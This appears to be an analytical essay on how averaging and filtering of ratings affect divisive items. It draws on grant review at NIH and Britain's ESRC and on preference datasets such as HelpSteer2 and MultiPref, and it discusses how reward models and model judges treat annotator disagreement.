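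There is a deeper reason these gains may not help divisive responses. Liu and colleagues propose telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of the population would prefer the response. The grade then predicts how a vote would go, but does not measure how strongly anyone feels. They prove that, if the average grade matches the true vote share, the expected training loss is the same with any number of levels. Finer grades make the data less noisy, but with unlimited data the reward model would learn the same scores as from plain votes. Those scores follow the Borda count, so finer grades would not raise the score of a response that a minority loves.

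The wording of the grades matters as much as their number. Ratings record how strongly labelers feel only if labelers are asked about it. Whitfill and Slocum did this by asking labelers how much they would pay to replace one response with another, which also put no upper limit on the answer.

### Scales that raters can extend

Another way to lift the limit is to let raters add classes to the rating scale when they want finer distinctions. Kharyal and colleagues' training method for simulated robots allows this, and also lets raters merge classes they see no need to distinguish. Early in training, when nearly everything the robot does is poor, raters can use several classes to separate the bad attempts. As the robot improves, they can merge those classes into one and add new ones at the top.

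Being able to add a class above 5 suits a changing model better than a fixed scale does, because a 5 from the first week needn't remain the highest score. The method allows this because it uses only the order of the classes. At each training step, it draws one example from every class, ranks the examples by the reward model's predictions, and penalizes the squared difference between each example's rank and its class. Adding a class above 5 therefore trains the reward model to rank that class's examples above the 5s, without specifying how much better they are.

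The method would be hard to use with many raters because the theory behind it assumes one person with consistent judgements. If one annotator has added a sixth class and another an eighth, a developer would need some way to decide whether those classes mean the same thing. Participants in the robot study reported low mental effort when giving ratings, but Kharyal and colleagues did not test the method on generated text.

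### Model judges that give too many top scores

Language model judges can also give many responses the maximum score. In *GRRM*, Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) measured how often two models gave translations the maximum score across seven test sets. Each model judged translations one at a time, then in groups.

| Judge | Top scores when judging alone | Top scores when judging in groups |
|---|---|---|
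| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28% to 64% | 22% to 40% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 19% to 47% | 3% to 13% |

Top scores can stop training altogether. A popular method called group relative policy optimization generates several responses to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average:

advantage = (response's score − group's mean score) / standard deviation of the group's scores

If every translation in the group gets the maximum reward, none of them is above average, and the model learns nothing from the prompt even if one translation is much better than the others. When Yang and colleagues trained a translation model with a judge that scored translations separately, the rewards approached the maximum early. With a judge that was given the whole group, they rose more slowly and continued to vary.

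Seeing the alternatives also made the scores more accurate. On a set of difficult translations full of idioms and slang, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy at scoring an expert's translation above a machine's was 51% when it judged the two separately and 89% when it judged them together. The groupwise scores still had a maximum, so the improvement came from context, not from a longer scale.

Not every model judge gives high scores this often. In Bansal and colleagues' experiment, GPT-3.5-Turbo gave fewer than 5% of responses a 7, while the human annotators gave 7s to a large share of them. A single model judge's top scores can still hide differences in quality, but they can't hide disagreement between raters as a panel's can, because there is only one rater.

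## Grant review and what averaged scores do to disputed proposals

Research on grant review can show what happens to a disputed item when an average decides the outcome. Most experiments on rating formats end once the ratings are collected, before any such decision. In grant review, experts score proposals on a short scale, the funder averages their scores, and the proposals with the best averages usually get the money. Scientists have long complained that this favours safe work that nobody objects to, and economists have tested the complaint with experiments and funding records.

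### From 1-to-9 scores to a funding decision

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) gives out more than $30 billion a year, mostly for biomedical research. According to NIH's *Request for Information (RFI) on Proposed Changes to Reporting Outcomes* (2026), each application is assigned to at least three members of a review panel, who write critiques and score the work's likely impact from 1 (exceptional) to 9 (poor). The panel normally discusses only the half of applications with the better average preliminary scores. After the discussion, every panel member gives a final score, including those not assigned to the application.

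NIH averages these final scores, rounds the mean to one decimal place and multiplies it by ten, so a mean of 2.3 becomes a final score of 23 (Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader, 2023, *Choose Your Moments*). Panels have about 20 members.

Suppose a proposal needs a mean of 2.0 to win funding on a scale from 1 (best) to 9 (worst). An enthusiast can score it only one point better than that, while a critic can score it seven points worse, so it takes seven 1s to offset a single 9. On a panel of 20, one critic has a limited effect on the mean. But which applications get discussed depends on only a few preliminary scores, and at that stage a disputed proposal with scores of 1, 1 and 8 averages 3.3 and ranks behind one with three 3s.

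NIH has 27 institutes and centres with their own budgets. For most of the period researchers have studied, each institute funded applications in order of score until its money ran out. Carson and colleagues cite an estimate that institutes departed from that order about 5% of the time. Around half of the institutes also set a payline, a score cutoff within which applications normally won funding.

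NIH stopped using paylines, the score cutoffs for funding, starting with the January 2026 funding round (NIH, 2025). Institute directors now weigh the scores together with the written critiques, the agency's priorities, applicants' career stages and the geographic spread of funding. Many institutes already worked this way, according to NIH (2026). The mean score still influences funding and helps determine which applications a panel discusses.

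In August 2026 NIH proposed going further by withholding the mean from applicants and its own staff. They would learn only whether an application was "most competitive" (the best 25% of scores), "competitive" (the next 25%) or not discussed. NIH would still use the mean to sort applications, so a few bad scores could push a disputed proposal down a category, and the officials choosing what to fund could not see how close it had come to the higher category. The Society for Neuroscience (2026) objected that withholding scores would give administrators more influence and make it harder to tell when they had overruled the reviewers.

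In a smaller change, summaries for applications in the January 2027 round include a sentence on how far the panel agreed, according to NIH's *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* (2026). Officials can then see that a panel was split, which the mean alone doesn't show.

### Three ways to get a poor average

Suppose ten reviewers score a bold proposal on a scale where 1 is best, and its mean of 4 falls well short of funding. All ten may have given it a 4 because they dislike risk. Or five may have given it a 1 and five a 7, in which case averaging hid the enthusiasm. The five who gave it a 1 might also have scored it far better if the scale had gone further.

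Individual scores are enough to tell a cautious panel from a split one, but they don't show whether reviewers felt more strongly than the scale let them express. To find out, a funder would have to add scores beyond the best one or ask reviewers how strongly they feel in some other way. None of the studies described here did this, so their evidence is mainly about caution and averaging.

### How scientists would combine the scores

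Researchers can't look up how disputed NIH proposals fared because NIH destroys the individual scores to protect reviewers' confidentiality (Azoulay and Greenblatt, 2025, *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*). Carson and colleagues therefore invented panels and asked scientists what they would do with those panels' scores.

The 313 participants had all won NIH grants. Each ranked four projects by funding priority, then did the same with three more sets of four. Every project had the title and abstract of a real grant, 30 invented reviewer scores, and a summary of the scores' average and spread. The researchers assigned the scores at random, so differences in project quality could not explain the results. For the analysis they reversed the scale so that 9 was best, and the figures below from this experiment use the reversed scale.

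If participants had agreed with NIH's rule, only the mean would have affected their rankings. The mean did matter most. Raising it by one standard deviation increased a project's chance of being the next choice by 18 percentage points, from a baseline of 33%. But participants also preferred disagreement. Raising the variance of the scores by one standard deviation, with the mean unchanged, increased the chance by 1.8 points. Carson and colleagues calculate that participants would accept a mean 0.1 points lower in exchange for one more unit of variance, which amounts to ranking projects by

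mean + 0.1 × variance

The preference is small, but it can change a project's rank a lot when many projects have similar means. Three of the invented projects show this (higher percentiles are better).

| Mean score | Variance | Percentile by mean alone | Percentile by scientists' preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.3 | 9.5 | about 50th | 63rd |
| 6.3 | 3.3 | about 50th | 44th |
| 6.5 | 2.3 | 63rd | 55th |

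A preference of this size would also reverse the result of the earlier worked example, in which a divisive response averaged 3.85 and a consensual one 4.00. Each step on a five-point scale covers twice as much of the range as a step on a nine-point scale, so the equivalent rule is mean + 0.2 × variance. The variances of the recorded scores are about 1.74 and 0.32, so the divisive response gets 4.20 and the consensual one 4.06.

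The scale already inflates the averages of bad responses that divide raters, and such a rule would raise them further if it were applied everywhere. The scientists favoured variance only when choosing their first and second projects, and were indifferent to it when deciding which project came third and which came last.

We would expect this pattern if people were correcting for the limits of the scale, which lower the averages of good but disputed items. Carson and colleagues did not test this explanation, and participants may instead have thought that bold ideas provoke arguments.

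Participants showed no extra preference for scores with two peaks, where some reviewers love the project and others hate it. The estimate is precise enough to rule out a preference as strong as the one for a higher mean, but not one as strong as the preference for variance. Participants did favour scores with a longer tail at the top, so they preferred a project with a few enthusiasts among moderate reviewers to one with a few critics among approving reviewers.

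Low and high scores had about equal weight. Replacing a 5 with a 1 lowered a project's chances about as much as replacing a 5 with a 9 raised them. This is evidence against the idea that scientists overreact to criticism when they read other people's scores.

It is also hard to reconcile with the estimated preference for variance. Replacing one of 30 scores with either a 1 or a 9 usually widens the spread, which the estimate implies participants like. If the scores average 6.3, the formula above implies that changing a 5 to a 9 should help about three times as much as changing it to a 1 hurts. The estimates for individual scores are noisy enough that both results could be roughly right, but the true preference for variance may be smaller than 0.1.

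Scientists closer to a project's subject were more tolerant of disagreement about it. Carson and colleagues measured closeness by the overlap between the project's standard medical keywords and those of the participant's own grants. Variance counted about 10% as much as the mean for a participant with average overlap, 16% as much for one whose overlap was a standard deviation above average, and almost nothing for one a standard deviation below. The effect came mainly from participants who said they always opened the abstracts, which suggests they were judging whether the disagreement was about something worthwhile.

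Tight budgets made scientists less tolerant of disputed proposals. In a second experiment, 250 other scientists chose four of ten projects to fund, then learned they could afford only three. The project they dropped tended to have more disputed scores than the ones they kept. When the budget instead rose to cover a fifth project, disagreement in the scores had no clear effect on which one they added.

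To estimate the practical effect, Carson and colleagues re-ranked four sets of scores, including two from real research competitions. About 10% of the funded projects would have changed under the preferences of scientists relatively close to the subject, and 4% to 6% under the average preferences of all participants. Most decisions would stay the same, but even 5% of NIH's budget pays for a lot of research.

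The experiment shows that experienced scientists would not combine scores as NIH did, but not that their rule would produce better science. Only about 9% of invited scientists took part, no real money was at stake, and participants saw scores without the reviewers' reasons.

### Caution before any averaging

Participants in that experiment read scores that other people had supposedly given. Scientists appear more cautious when they score proposals themselves. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (*The Novelty Paradox & Bias for Normal Science*, 2012) tested this in a real grant competition at a medical school. They recruited 142 faculty members to evaluate 150 proposals on a hormone-related disease and assigned the proposals to them at random. Applicants and evaluators did not know each other's identities.

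The researchers measured novelty by how much a proposal combined keywords that had not appeared together in more than 22 million medical publications. A proposal one standard deviation more novel ranked 4.5 percentile points lower, or about seven places out of 150. Doubts about feasibility could explain less than half of this drop.

Individual evaluators gave novel proposals lower scores, so a different aggregation rule would not remove the whole penalty. If every evaluator gives a novel proposal a mediocre score, there is no high score for averaging to hide. Similarly, a rare language model response may score badly because annotators find it strange, even if they all agree and the scale is high enough to record all their opinions.

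Gallo and Schmaling (2022), in *Peer review*, studied risk instead of novelty. They asked 605 experienced grant reviewers to score two invented proposal summaries from 1 (best) to 9. One summary had no weaknesses. The other had a risky research plan, an inexperienced lead scientist, or both. The risky versions all described the work's significance and innovation in the same way.

When the risk lay in the scientist, 65% of reviewers scored the risky version worse than the flawless one. This rose to 79% when the risk lay in the plan and 88% when it lay in both. Reviewers' opinions of a proposal's strengths also mattered less when it was risky. The innovation score strongly predicted the overall score for the flawless proposal, but predicted it less strongly for the risky one. Gallo and Schmaling conclude that risks influenced scores more than strengths did.

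The study's design made that conclusion more likely, because the researchers deliberately varied the risks and held the strengths nearly constant. The summaries were also more specific about risks than about benefits. In one, side effects found in the first stage could prevent the later stages, whereas the promised benefit was only a "high potential for translational impact". Gallo and Schmaling acknowledge that this difference in detail may have influenced reviewers. A more even test would vary both risks and benefits, for example by pairing the same risk with a modest benefit and then an enormous one.

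Scores also varied more for riskier versions, which seems to connect risk with disagreement. But some of this is because scores can't vary as much when their mean is near the end of the scale. The researchers wrote the flawless summary to score 1 or 2, and at a mean of 1.5 the variance can be at most 3.75, compared with 15 at a mean of 4.

A personality questionnaire meant to measure reviewers' tolerance for risk did not predict their overall scores. The differences between reviewers may therefore come less from temperament than from how they score a given risk. If so, clearer instructions could reduce some of the variation in scores, as they did for the restaurant descriptions that Howcroft and Rieser examined.

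### Risky grants and single bad reviews

Experiments can isolate a cause, but their reviewers know that no career, or only a little money, depends on the result. Funding records cover decisions with real consequences. Azoulay and Greenblatt studied 103,164 funding periods, or cycles, of NIH's main research grant from 1980 to 2015 to see whether scientists whose work had been risky in one cycle were less likely to get another. Overall, scientists renewed 45.2% of cycles.

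The records contain no direct measure of risk, so Azoulay and Greenblatt calculated four indirect ones from the papers each grant produced. The table compares the riskiest tenth of grants with the safest tenth, after adjusting for characteristics of the scientist, grant and institution.

| Measure of risk | What it captures | Gap in renewal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme outcomes | Distance between the grant's most and least cited papers | 9.5 points |
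| Disruption | Later work cites a paper but ignores the sources it built on | 11.1 points |
| Pivoting | The scientist moves away from their own earlier topics | 6.9 points |
| Standing out | Topics that other funded scientists in the field don't study | 4.0 points |

Risky grants were renewed less often on all four measures, but novel work was renewed more often. Azoulay and Greenblatt counted work as novel if it paired keywords that researchers anywhere had first combined within the previous three years. The advantage for novelty was about as large as the disadvantage for risk, and adjusting for novelty barely changed the risk results.

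This result seems to contradict Boudreau and colleagues, possibly because the two groups studied different stages of review. Evaluators at the medical school judged early ideas from anonymous applicants. The scientists seeking NIH renewals had already won funding once and published results. Reviewers may distrust a new combination of topics when it is only proposed but reward it once it has worked. The NIH records would also omit some of the novel proposals that reviewers distrusted most, because those never got a first grant.

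The NIH results are also a reason to distinguish divisive from unusual responses, because a preference for safe items does not prove a preference for familiar ones.

The records can't show how the risk penalty arises. Panel members may have agreed on mediocre scores for risky work, or they may have disagreed, with the average hiding the high scores. Some scientists may not have applied for renewal. Azoulay and Greenblatt also present the gaps as correlations, not causal effects, because scientists who do risky work could differ from others in ways the records don't capture.

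Britain's Economic and Social Research Council keeps individual reviews, so researchers can examine the effect of one bad score. Jerrim and de Vries (2020), in *Are peer-reviews of grant proposals reliable?*, analysed 4,144 proposals and 15,047 reviews from the council. Reviewers give each proposal an overall grade from 1 (poor) to 6 (outstanding). The council typically rejects proposals that average below 4.5, and panels discuss the rest.

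One negative review was associated with a drop in the chance of funding from about 55% to about 25%, even when the other reviews were good. A large drop is likely on a small panel because each grade has a large effect on the average. The most common number of reviews was three. If two reviewers grade a proposal 6 (outstanding) and the third grades it 1, the average is 4.33, which is below the usual cutoff. Grades of 5, 5 and 3 also average 4.33, while 5, 5 and 4 average 4.67, which is above the cutoff.

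A bad review lowers a proposal's average under any fair use of the scores, and the reviewer may have found a real flaw that the others missed, so the harm to the proposal is not enough to show that panels give bad reviews too much weight. Showing that would require comparing proposals with the same average, some with one bad review and others with uniformly decent ones.

Jerrim and de Vries also found a strong reason to average. Two reviewers' scores for the same proposal had a correlation of only about 0.2, so a single score reveals little about what another reviewer would think. The standard formula for the reliability of an average of k such reviews is

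reliability = 0.2k / (1 + 0.2(k − 1))

This is the correlation we would expect between the average scores of two separate panels of k reviewers. It is 0.43 for three reviewers and 0.71 for ten. So if a proposal has one true quality and reviewers perceive it with error, averaging is a good way to estimate that quality, and one reviewer's enthusiasm is weak evidence of it. But the formula treats every difference between reviewers as error, including disagreements about which research is worth doing.

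High scores can also come from people with a reason to be generous. The council let applicants nominate some of their own reviewers, who almost always gave high scores. Those scores had almost no relation to the independent reviewers' scores, yet a positive score from a nominated reviewer was strongly linked to funding. An aggregation rule that gives extra weight to enthusiasm would increase the influence of these scores. Carson and colleagues mention a related problem at NIH, which has changed its scoring over the years to discourage reviewers from inflating a favourite's score and marking down its competitors.

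### Whether disputed proposals turn out better

The case for funding disputed proposals depends on what they achieve. In *Do funding applications where peer reviewers disagree have higher citations?*, Barnett, Glisson and Gallo (2018) compared reviewers' scores with later citations for 227 biomedical projects. Each application had 2 to 18 reviewers (median 10), who scored it from 1.0 (best) to 5.0 (worst). The researchers measured disagreement by the standard deviation of the scores and the gap between the best and worst.

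Projects with better average scores later got more citations, and those with the best averages got about twice the normal number for their field and year. Neither measure of disagreement predicted citations once the average score was taken into account. Disputed projects also did not show the wider mix of failures and great successes that one would expect if disagreement signaled high risk and high reward.

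This is the most direct test of the idea, but the sample leaves out the proposals that matter most, those with one great admirer and several lukewarm reviewers. The funder chose the 227 projects from 2,063 applications, largely by average score. A proposal of that kind would have had too poor an average to be funded, so the study could not count its citations. When reviewers disagreed about a funded project, it was nearly always because most of them liked it and someone gave it a poor score. The standard deviation of a project's scores had a correlation of 0.80 with its worst score and only 0.05 with its best.

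The result is therefore decent evidence that a lone critic isn't a sign of a hidden breakthrough, but it provides almost no evidence about a lone enthusiast. Barnett and colleagues also made rare successes less prominent by using the logarithm of citations, which stopped a few heavily cited projects from dominating. That is normally sensible, but a funder looking for breakthroughs cares about exactly those projects.

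Developers face the same problem if they keep only responses with high average ratings and then check whether raters' disagreement about those responses predicts anything. A fair test must include some responses with low average ratings, just as a fair test of grant review requires a funder to support some proposals it would normally reject.

Azoulay and Greenblatt reasoned that if panels hold risky work to a higher standard, the risky grants that still win renewal should perform better than the safe ones. Patents did cite papers from the risky renewed grants more often. This held for all four measures of risk, although for extreme outcomes it reversed after adjusting for the scientist's productivity in the previous cycle. The risk penalty tended to be larger for new investigators and for novel topics, where reviewers have the least basis for confident predictions.

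Azoulay and Greenblatt take this as a sign that the penalty is too large, though they allow that some extra scrutiny of risky work makes sense. The patent evidence is suggestive, but it concerns risk rather than disagreement. A project can be risky without dividing its reviewers, who may all see the risk and give it the same score.

### How far grants resemble chatbot responses

A funder pays for many projects at once, so it can tolerate some failures. Suppose ten safe grants each produce research worth 3 units, while nine of ten risky ones produce nothing and the tenth produces research worth 50. The risky grants produce 50 units in total, and the safe ones produce 30. The public also benefits from a discovery regardless of which laboratory made it.

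A developer can add up value across millions of users, much as a funder does across projects, and a response that delights some users and bores others may have the highest total. But the gains and losses fall on different people. Patients can benefit from a successful drug even if nine other projects failed, whereas a chatbot user usually reads one response and, if they dislike it, gets no benefit from other people's enjoyment of it.

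A bad model response can also do more harm than a failed grant. A failed grant wastes money and some of the scientists' time, but its results may still teach other researchers something. A bad response to a medical question can hurt the person who follows it. If one annotator in five objects to such a response, that objection may be the most useful rating in the set, and a developer has good reason to be more cautious than a funder.

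Grant reviewers also disagree for a different reason than annotators do. They are largely predicting whether the research will work and how much it will matter, and later events can prove some of them wrong. When Marshall and Warren proposed in 1984 that bacteria cause stomach ulcers, most experts blamed stress and acid. An experiment could settle the question, and the sceptics turned out to be wrong. No such experiment could settle whether a long or a short response about gold and silver necklaces is better, because both groups of annotators may be right about what they like.

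A funder backs a disputed proposal partly because its enthusiasts may have noticed something that everyone else missed. That reason mostly disappears when the disagreement is about taste, which weakens the argument from grants. But the argument also gets stronger, because the best defence of averaging is that it cancels errors, and a difference in taste is not an error. Developers, unlike funders, can also give each response to the people who like it. The coffee simulation by Brodkey and colleagues showed a small gain of this kind.

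Grant review and annotation also follow different procedures. NIH panel members discuss a proposal before giving their final scores, and Azoulay and Greenblatt cite an experiment in which evaluators lowered their scores after seeing lower ones by more than they raised them after seeing higher ones. Annotators usually work alone, so most feedback data is free of this pressure. However, grant applicants have more than one route to funding, while a language model trained with one reward model has no alternative to that model's scores. NIH runs separate programmes for high-risk research, although these made up only 1.4% of comparable awards in 2021, and some foundations let a single enthusiastic reviewer approve a project.

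Grant review may most closely resemble human feedback training in how applicants adapt. Scientists learn what panels fund and propose more of it. In a survey that Azoulay and Greenblatt cite, 78% of scientists with grants from an emergency programme called Fast Grants said they would change their research significantly if funders' demands did not constrain them. A penalty on risky proposals can therefore reduce the number that panels see. Training changes a language model in a similar way, so after enough updates, annotators would rarely see the divisive responses that some of them might have loved.

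Some chatbot users are in nearly the same position as a funder. A novelist who asks for five opening lines and keeps one doesn't mind if four are useless. If all five are bold and each has an independent 30% chance of delighting the novelist, there is an 83% chance that at least one will. Five competent lines that nobody dislikes could be worth less to the novelist, even if each had a higher average rating.

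## How feedback datasets treat disagreement among annotators

Builders of feedback datasets often discard some of an item's ratings before averaging the rest, and they discard some items entirely. As a result, a developer who downloads the finished dataset may see far less disagreement than the annotators expressed.

### How HelpSteer2's builders chose which ratings to keep

For Nvidia's *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong et al., 2024), about 1,000 US annotators scored pairs of responses from 1 to 5 for helpfulness and four other qualities. Three people judged each item, and two more judged it if the first three helpfulness scores differed by more than 2 points. Items had 3.41 annotators on average, which suggests that about a fifth needed the two extra annotators.

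For each item, Nvidia kept only the three sets of scores that agreed most, out of as many as five. Scale AI, which supplied the annotators, also removed the work of people who consistently disagreed with others. Finally, Nvidia dropped every item whose remaining helpfulness scores still differed by more than 2 points, about 10% of the total. Altogether, the two companies excluded roughly half of all annotations.

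Chance-corrected agreement on helpfulness started at 0.465. It rose to 0.706 after the team clarified the instructions and kept only the closest three scores, and to 0.791 after it dropped the most disputed items. The clearer instructions probably helped, because the original ones didn't say how to score helpfulness when the prompt itself was unclear. But keeping only the closest scores raises measured agreement even if nobody's judgement has improved, so these figures can't show how much of the original disagreement came from confusion. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some of it reflects individual preferences. They chose the 2-point limit as a compromise between removing noise and keeping data.

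### Whose opinions disappear

Suppose five annotators give a response 5, 5, 2, 2 and 1, for an average of 3. The rule keeps the three closest scores, 2, 2 and 1, which average about 1.7. These lie within 2 points of each other, so the item stays in the dataset. A reward model trained on it learns to score the response low, and the target score doesn't reflect the two annotators who gave it top marks. If the scores are 1, 1, 4, 4 and 5 instead, the rule keeps 4, 4 and 5 and drops the scores of the two annotators who strongly disliked the response.

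The 2-point limit does little to prevent this. Any five whole-number scores between 1 and 5 include three within 2 points of each other, because the middle score can't be more than 2 points from both the lowest and the highest. So the limit can only remove items with fewer than five usable scores, or items where annotators who agreed about one response disagreed about the other. When a full panel of five splits over a single response, the dataset usually records one side's scores as a consensus.

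Over many panels, the rule favours the majority's rating. In the earlier example, 30% of raters give the response a 5 and 70% give it a 2, for an average of 2.9. Only 16% of five-person panels will contain three or more 5s, so the rule lowers the expected average to about 2.5. Each panel ends up with either three 5s or three 2s, so its final ratings don't show that raters disagreed.

The divisive response from the earlier worked example does better, because about two thirds of its raters give it a 4 or a 5. If a developer collected five scores each time and kept the three closest together, its expected average would rise from 3.85 to about 4.2, above the consensual response, which stays at 4.00. This kind of filtering can therefore raise the average of a divisive response that most people like and lower the average of one that only a minority loves.

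Wang and colleagues applied the same rule to the comparisons in HelpSteer2-Preference, where grades run from −3 (first response much better) to 3 (second much better). The team kept the three closest grades, averaged them and rounded the result. In one example, four annotators gave −3, −1, 2 and 3. The closest three, −1, 2 and 3, span 4 points, so the team dropped the pair. It dropped about 10% of pairs for this reason.

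With graded comparisons, the rule can reverse the preference that averaging all the grades would give. If two annotators find the second response much better and three find the first slightly better, the grades are 3, 3, −1, −1 and −1. Their average is 0.6 in favour of the second response, but the rule keeps only the three −1s and records a slight preference for the first.

The team also left out of training the 22% of pairs whose average grade rounded to 0, such as a pair graded −1, −1 and 1. This step probably removed few strong preferences, because the average of three grades within 2 points of each other can round to 0 only if all three are slight preferences. However, the team may already have discarded a stronger grade for the same pair. After both steps, 7,118 pairs remained and agreement had risen from 0.489 to 0.878.

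### What other dataset builders do

Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used much the same procedure for *HelpSteer3-Preference*, with more than 6,400 annotators and a finished dataset of 40,476 pairs. They also removed a pair if even one annotator had marked both responses as invalid. In their view, a wide spread of grades suggests that a task was "overly subjective" or that annotators missed something important. More careful annotators could resolve the disagreement only if something was missed, so a developer would want to treat the two cases differently.

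The strength of the grades may also depend on who manages the annotators. Scale AI's annotators mostly gave clear preferences, while the overall grades from a second company, Translated, clustered around zero. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its annotators to make stronger judgements, though Translated's prompts may also have been easier.

Some dataset builders keep more of the disagreement. *ResponseRank* (2025) describes MultiPref, in which two people with graduate degrees in the relevant field and two crowdworkers judge each pair. MultiPref's official labels come from a majority vote, but the individual judgements are also available. In PRISM and Community Alignment, the person who writes a prompt also judges the responses to it, according to *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026). PluriHarms, a 2026 dataset, has ratings of how harmful prompts are, not of how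 good responses are.

| Dataset | People per item | Scale | How builders settle conflicts | Individual judgements available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 (2024) | 3 to 5 | 1 to 5 for each response | Keep the closest three, drop wide spreads, average | Yes, after an update |
| HelpSteer3-Preference (2025) | 3 to 5 | Six grades, no tie | Keep the closest three, drop wide spreads, average and round | Yes |
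| MultiPref (2025) | 4 | Four grades and a tie | Majority vote | Yes |
| PRISM (2024) | Usually 1 | 1 to 100 for each response | No second opinion to reconcile | Yes |
| Community Alignment (2025) | At least 10 on 2,582 prompts | Best of four responses | Separate judgements | Yes |
| PluriHarms (2026) | Up to 100 | 0 to 100 for harm | Separate judgements | Yes |

The Community Alignment dataset also changed what annotators see. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) explains that a model's ordinary responses to a prompt are so alike that people have little chance to reveal different preferences. The dataset therefore uses candidate responses that were deliberately generated to differ from each other. Better averaging can't solve this problem, because annotators can't show that they like a kind of response they never see.

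When a dataset includes each annotator's judgements, other researchers can undo its builder's choices about how to handle disagreement. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, point out that HelpSteer2 originally came with only average scores, and they urge other builders to publish each annotator's answers as well. Fang and colleagues used the individual judgements in MultiPref, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 to train reward models on the share of votes for each response.

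Such openness is rare in the wider field. Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, used a language model to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers on language technology. The table shows how annotation practices in these papers changed over time.

| | 2018–2021 | 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Paper gives the number of annotators per item | 69% | 63% |
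| Majority vote settles disagreements | 14% | 12% |
| Annotators discuss until they agree | 3.0% | 5.5% |
| Dataset keeps the full spread of labels | 0.4% | 0.6% |
| No method of settling disagreements | 77% | 76% |
| Researchers filter annotations afterwards | 28% | 24% |

The large "no method" category includes plain averaging and tasks with one annotator per item, so it doesn't mean that three quarters of researchers ignored conflicts. The model's answers matched human coders' only moderately well on filtering and on settling disagreements. Even so, only 11 of the 1,901 tasks from the later period used a method that kept the full spread of labels.

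### When one person judges each comparison

*Beyond the Binary* (Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues, 2024) describes using a single annotator per comparison as the convention. *ResponseRank* imitates this by randomly picking one of MultiPref's four judgements for each comparison. A dataset built this way shows no disagreement because each item has only one judgement, but averaging still happens inside the reward model.

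Suppose 100 annotators each judge a different pair of responses, one playful and one plain, and 30 choose the playful one. If the reward model can't distinguish one pair from another, its loss is smallest when it gives the playful response a 30% chance of winning, which means scoring the plain response higher by log(70/30), or about 0.85. This is the same gap as for the earlier pair on which ten annotators split seven to three. Scores from 1 to 5 average out in the same way.

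When only one annotator rates the responses to each prompt, nobody can identify dissenters, so a filter like the one used for HelpSteer2 can't exclude their ratings. The developer also can't tell which responses are divisive. But a fixed budget covers more prompts this way, so the choice isn't obviously wrong.

Real pairs of responses differ in many ways, though, and a reward model may link people's conflicting choices to an irrelevant difference. In early experiments for *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), mixing pairs with opposite preferences led reward models to rely on spurious cues such as text format, so the developers avoided conflicting preferences in their data.

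Padmakumar and colleagues tested how well a popular reward model predicts what a group would prefer. For 150 pairs of responses, three people estimated how many out of ten users would choose each response. The model's predictions correlated with those estimates at 0.80 when the prompt had one correct answer, but only 0.57 when it had several. They then had a language model cast ten simulated votes on each training pair, and used the votes to adjust how large a gap the reward model should learn between the two responses' scores. This raised the correlation to 0.63 for prompts with several correct answers and left it almost unchanged for prompts with one. Three people's estimates are a weak substitute for real users' choices, but the result fits the idea that reward models trained on single votes learn least about matters of taste.

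### What annotators disagree about

Zhang and colleagues concluded that most disagreement among annotators isn't error. If it were, dropping disputed items would do little harm. They found these causes in the pairs they sampled. A pair could have several, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
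| Ambiguous prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Claims that the model lacks an ability | 4% | 4% |

Length is the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets, so a filter probably removes mostly ordinary disagreement about presentation rather than enthusiasm for bold or original writing. Aesthetic taste is the category most likely to include responses that some people love. In one example, annotators had to choose between two nonsense-verse recipes for refried beans in the style of Lewis Carroll's "Jabberwocky".

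Some of the disagreement is strong. In 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, at least one annotator found the first response significantly better while another found the second significantly better.

Even the errors don't always justify removing the minority's ratings. Most are mistakes in the responses, which some annotators may miss or take less seriously than others. If two of five annotators notice that a confident answer is false and score it 1, while the other three score it 4, keeping the three closest scores removes the ratings of the two who were right.

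### Reward models that treat split votes as unanimous

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether reward models can detect strongly disputed pairs. In a standard reward model, the only sign of disagreement is a small gap between the two scores. The researchers calculated the probability that a randomly chosen disputed pair would look more disputed than a randomly chosen undisputed one, which would be 0.5 for guessing.

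| Reward model | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, trained on majority labels | 0.458 | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry, trained on every vote | 0.438 | 0.489 |
| Predicts a mean and a variance for each response | 0.615 | 0.582 |
| Predicts the share of raters giving each score from 1 to 5 | | 0.648 |

The standard models did slightly worse than guessing, even when trained on every annotator's vote. Two large public reward models scored 0.494 and 0.400 on MultiPref. The model that predicted a variance picked the preferred response on MultiPref about as accurately as the model trained on majority labels (66.4% against 66.3%).

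The scores are low partly because reward gaps also tend to be small when annotators agree that two responses are equally good, so a method that looks for small gaps will mislabel ties as disputes. But Zhang and colleagues also found that the gaps for disputed pairs were about as large as those for pairs with a clear winner. A language model trained on such rewards gains about as much from siding with the majority on a matter of taste as from giving a plainly better answer.

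Language models used as judges have the same problem. The judge in this study picked a winner in 74% of disputed MultiPref pairs and 73% of pairs with a clear winner, but in only 43% of pairs that annotators agreed were tied. When annotators disagreed about whether a model should comply with a request, the judge preferred the response that complied 68% of the time and the refusal 18% of the time. Zhang and colleagues recommend removing divisive prompts from general benchmarks that use such judges. That would make the benchmarks fairer, but developers would need another way to test how a model handles those prompts.

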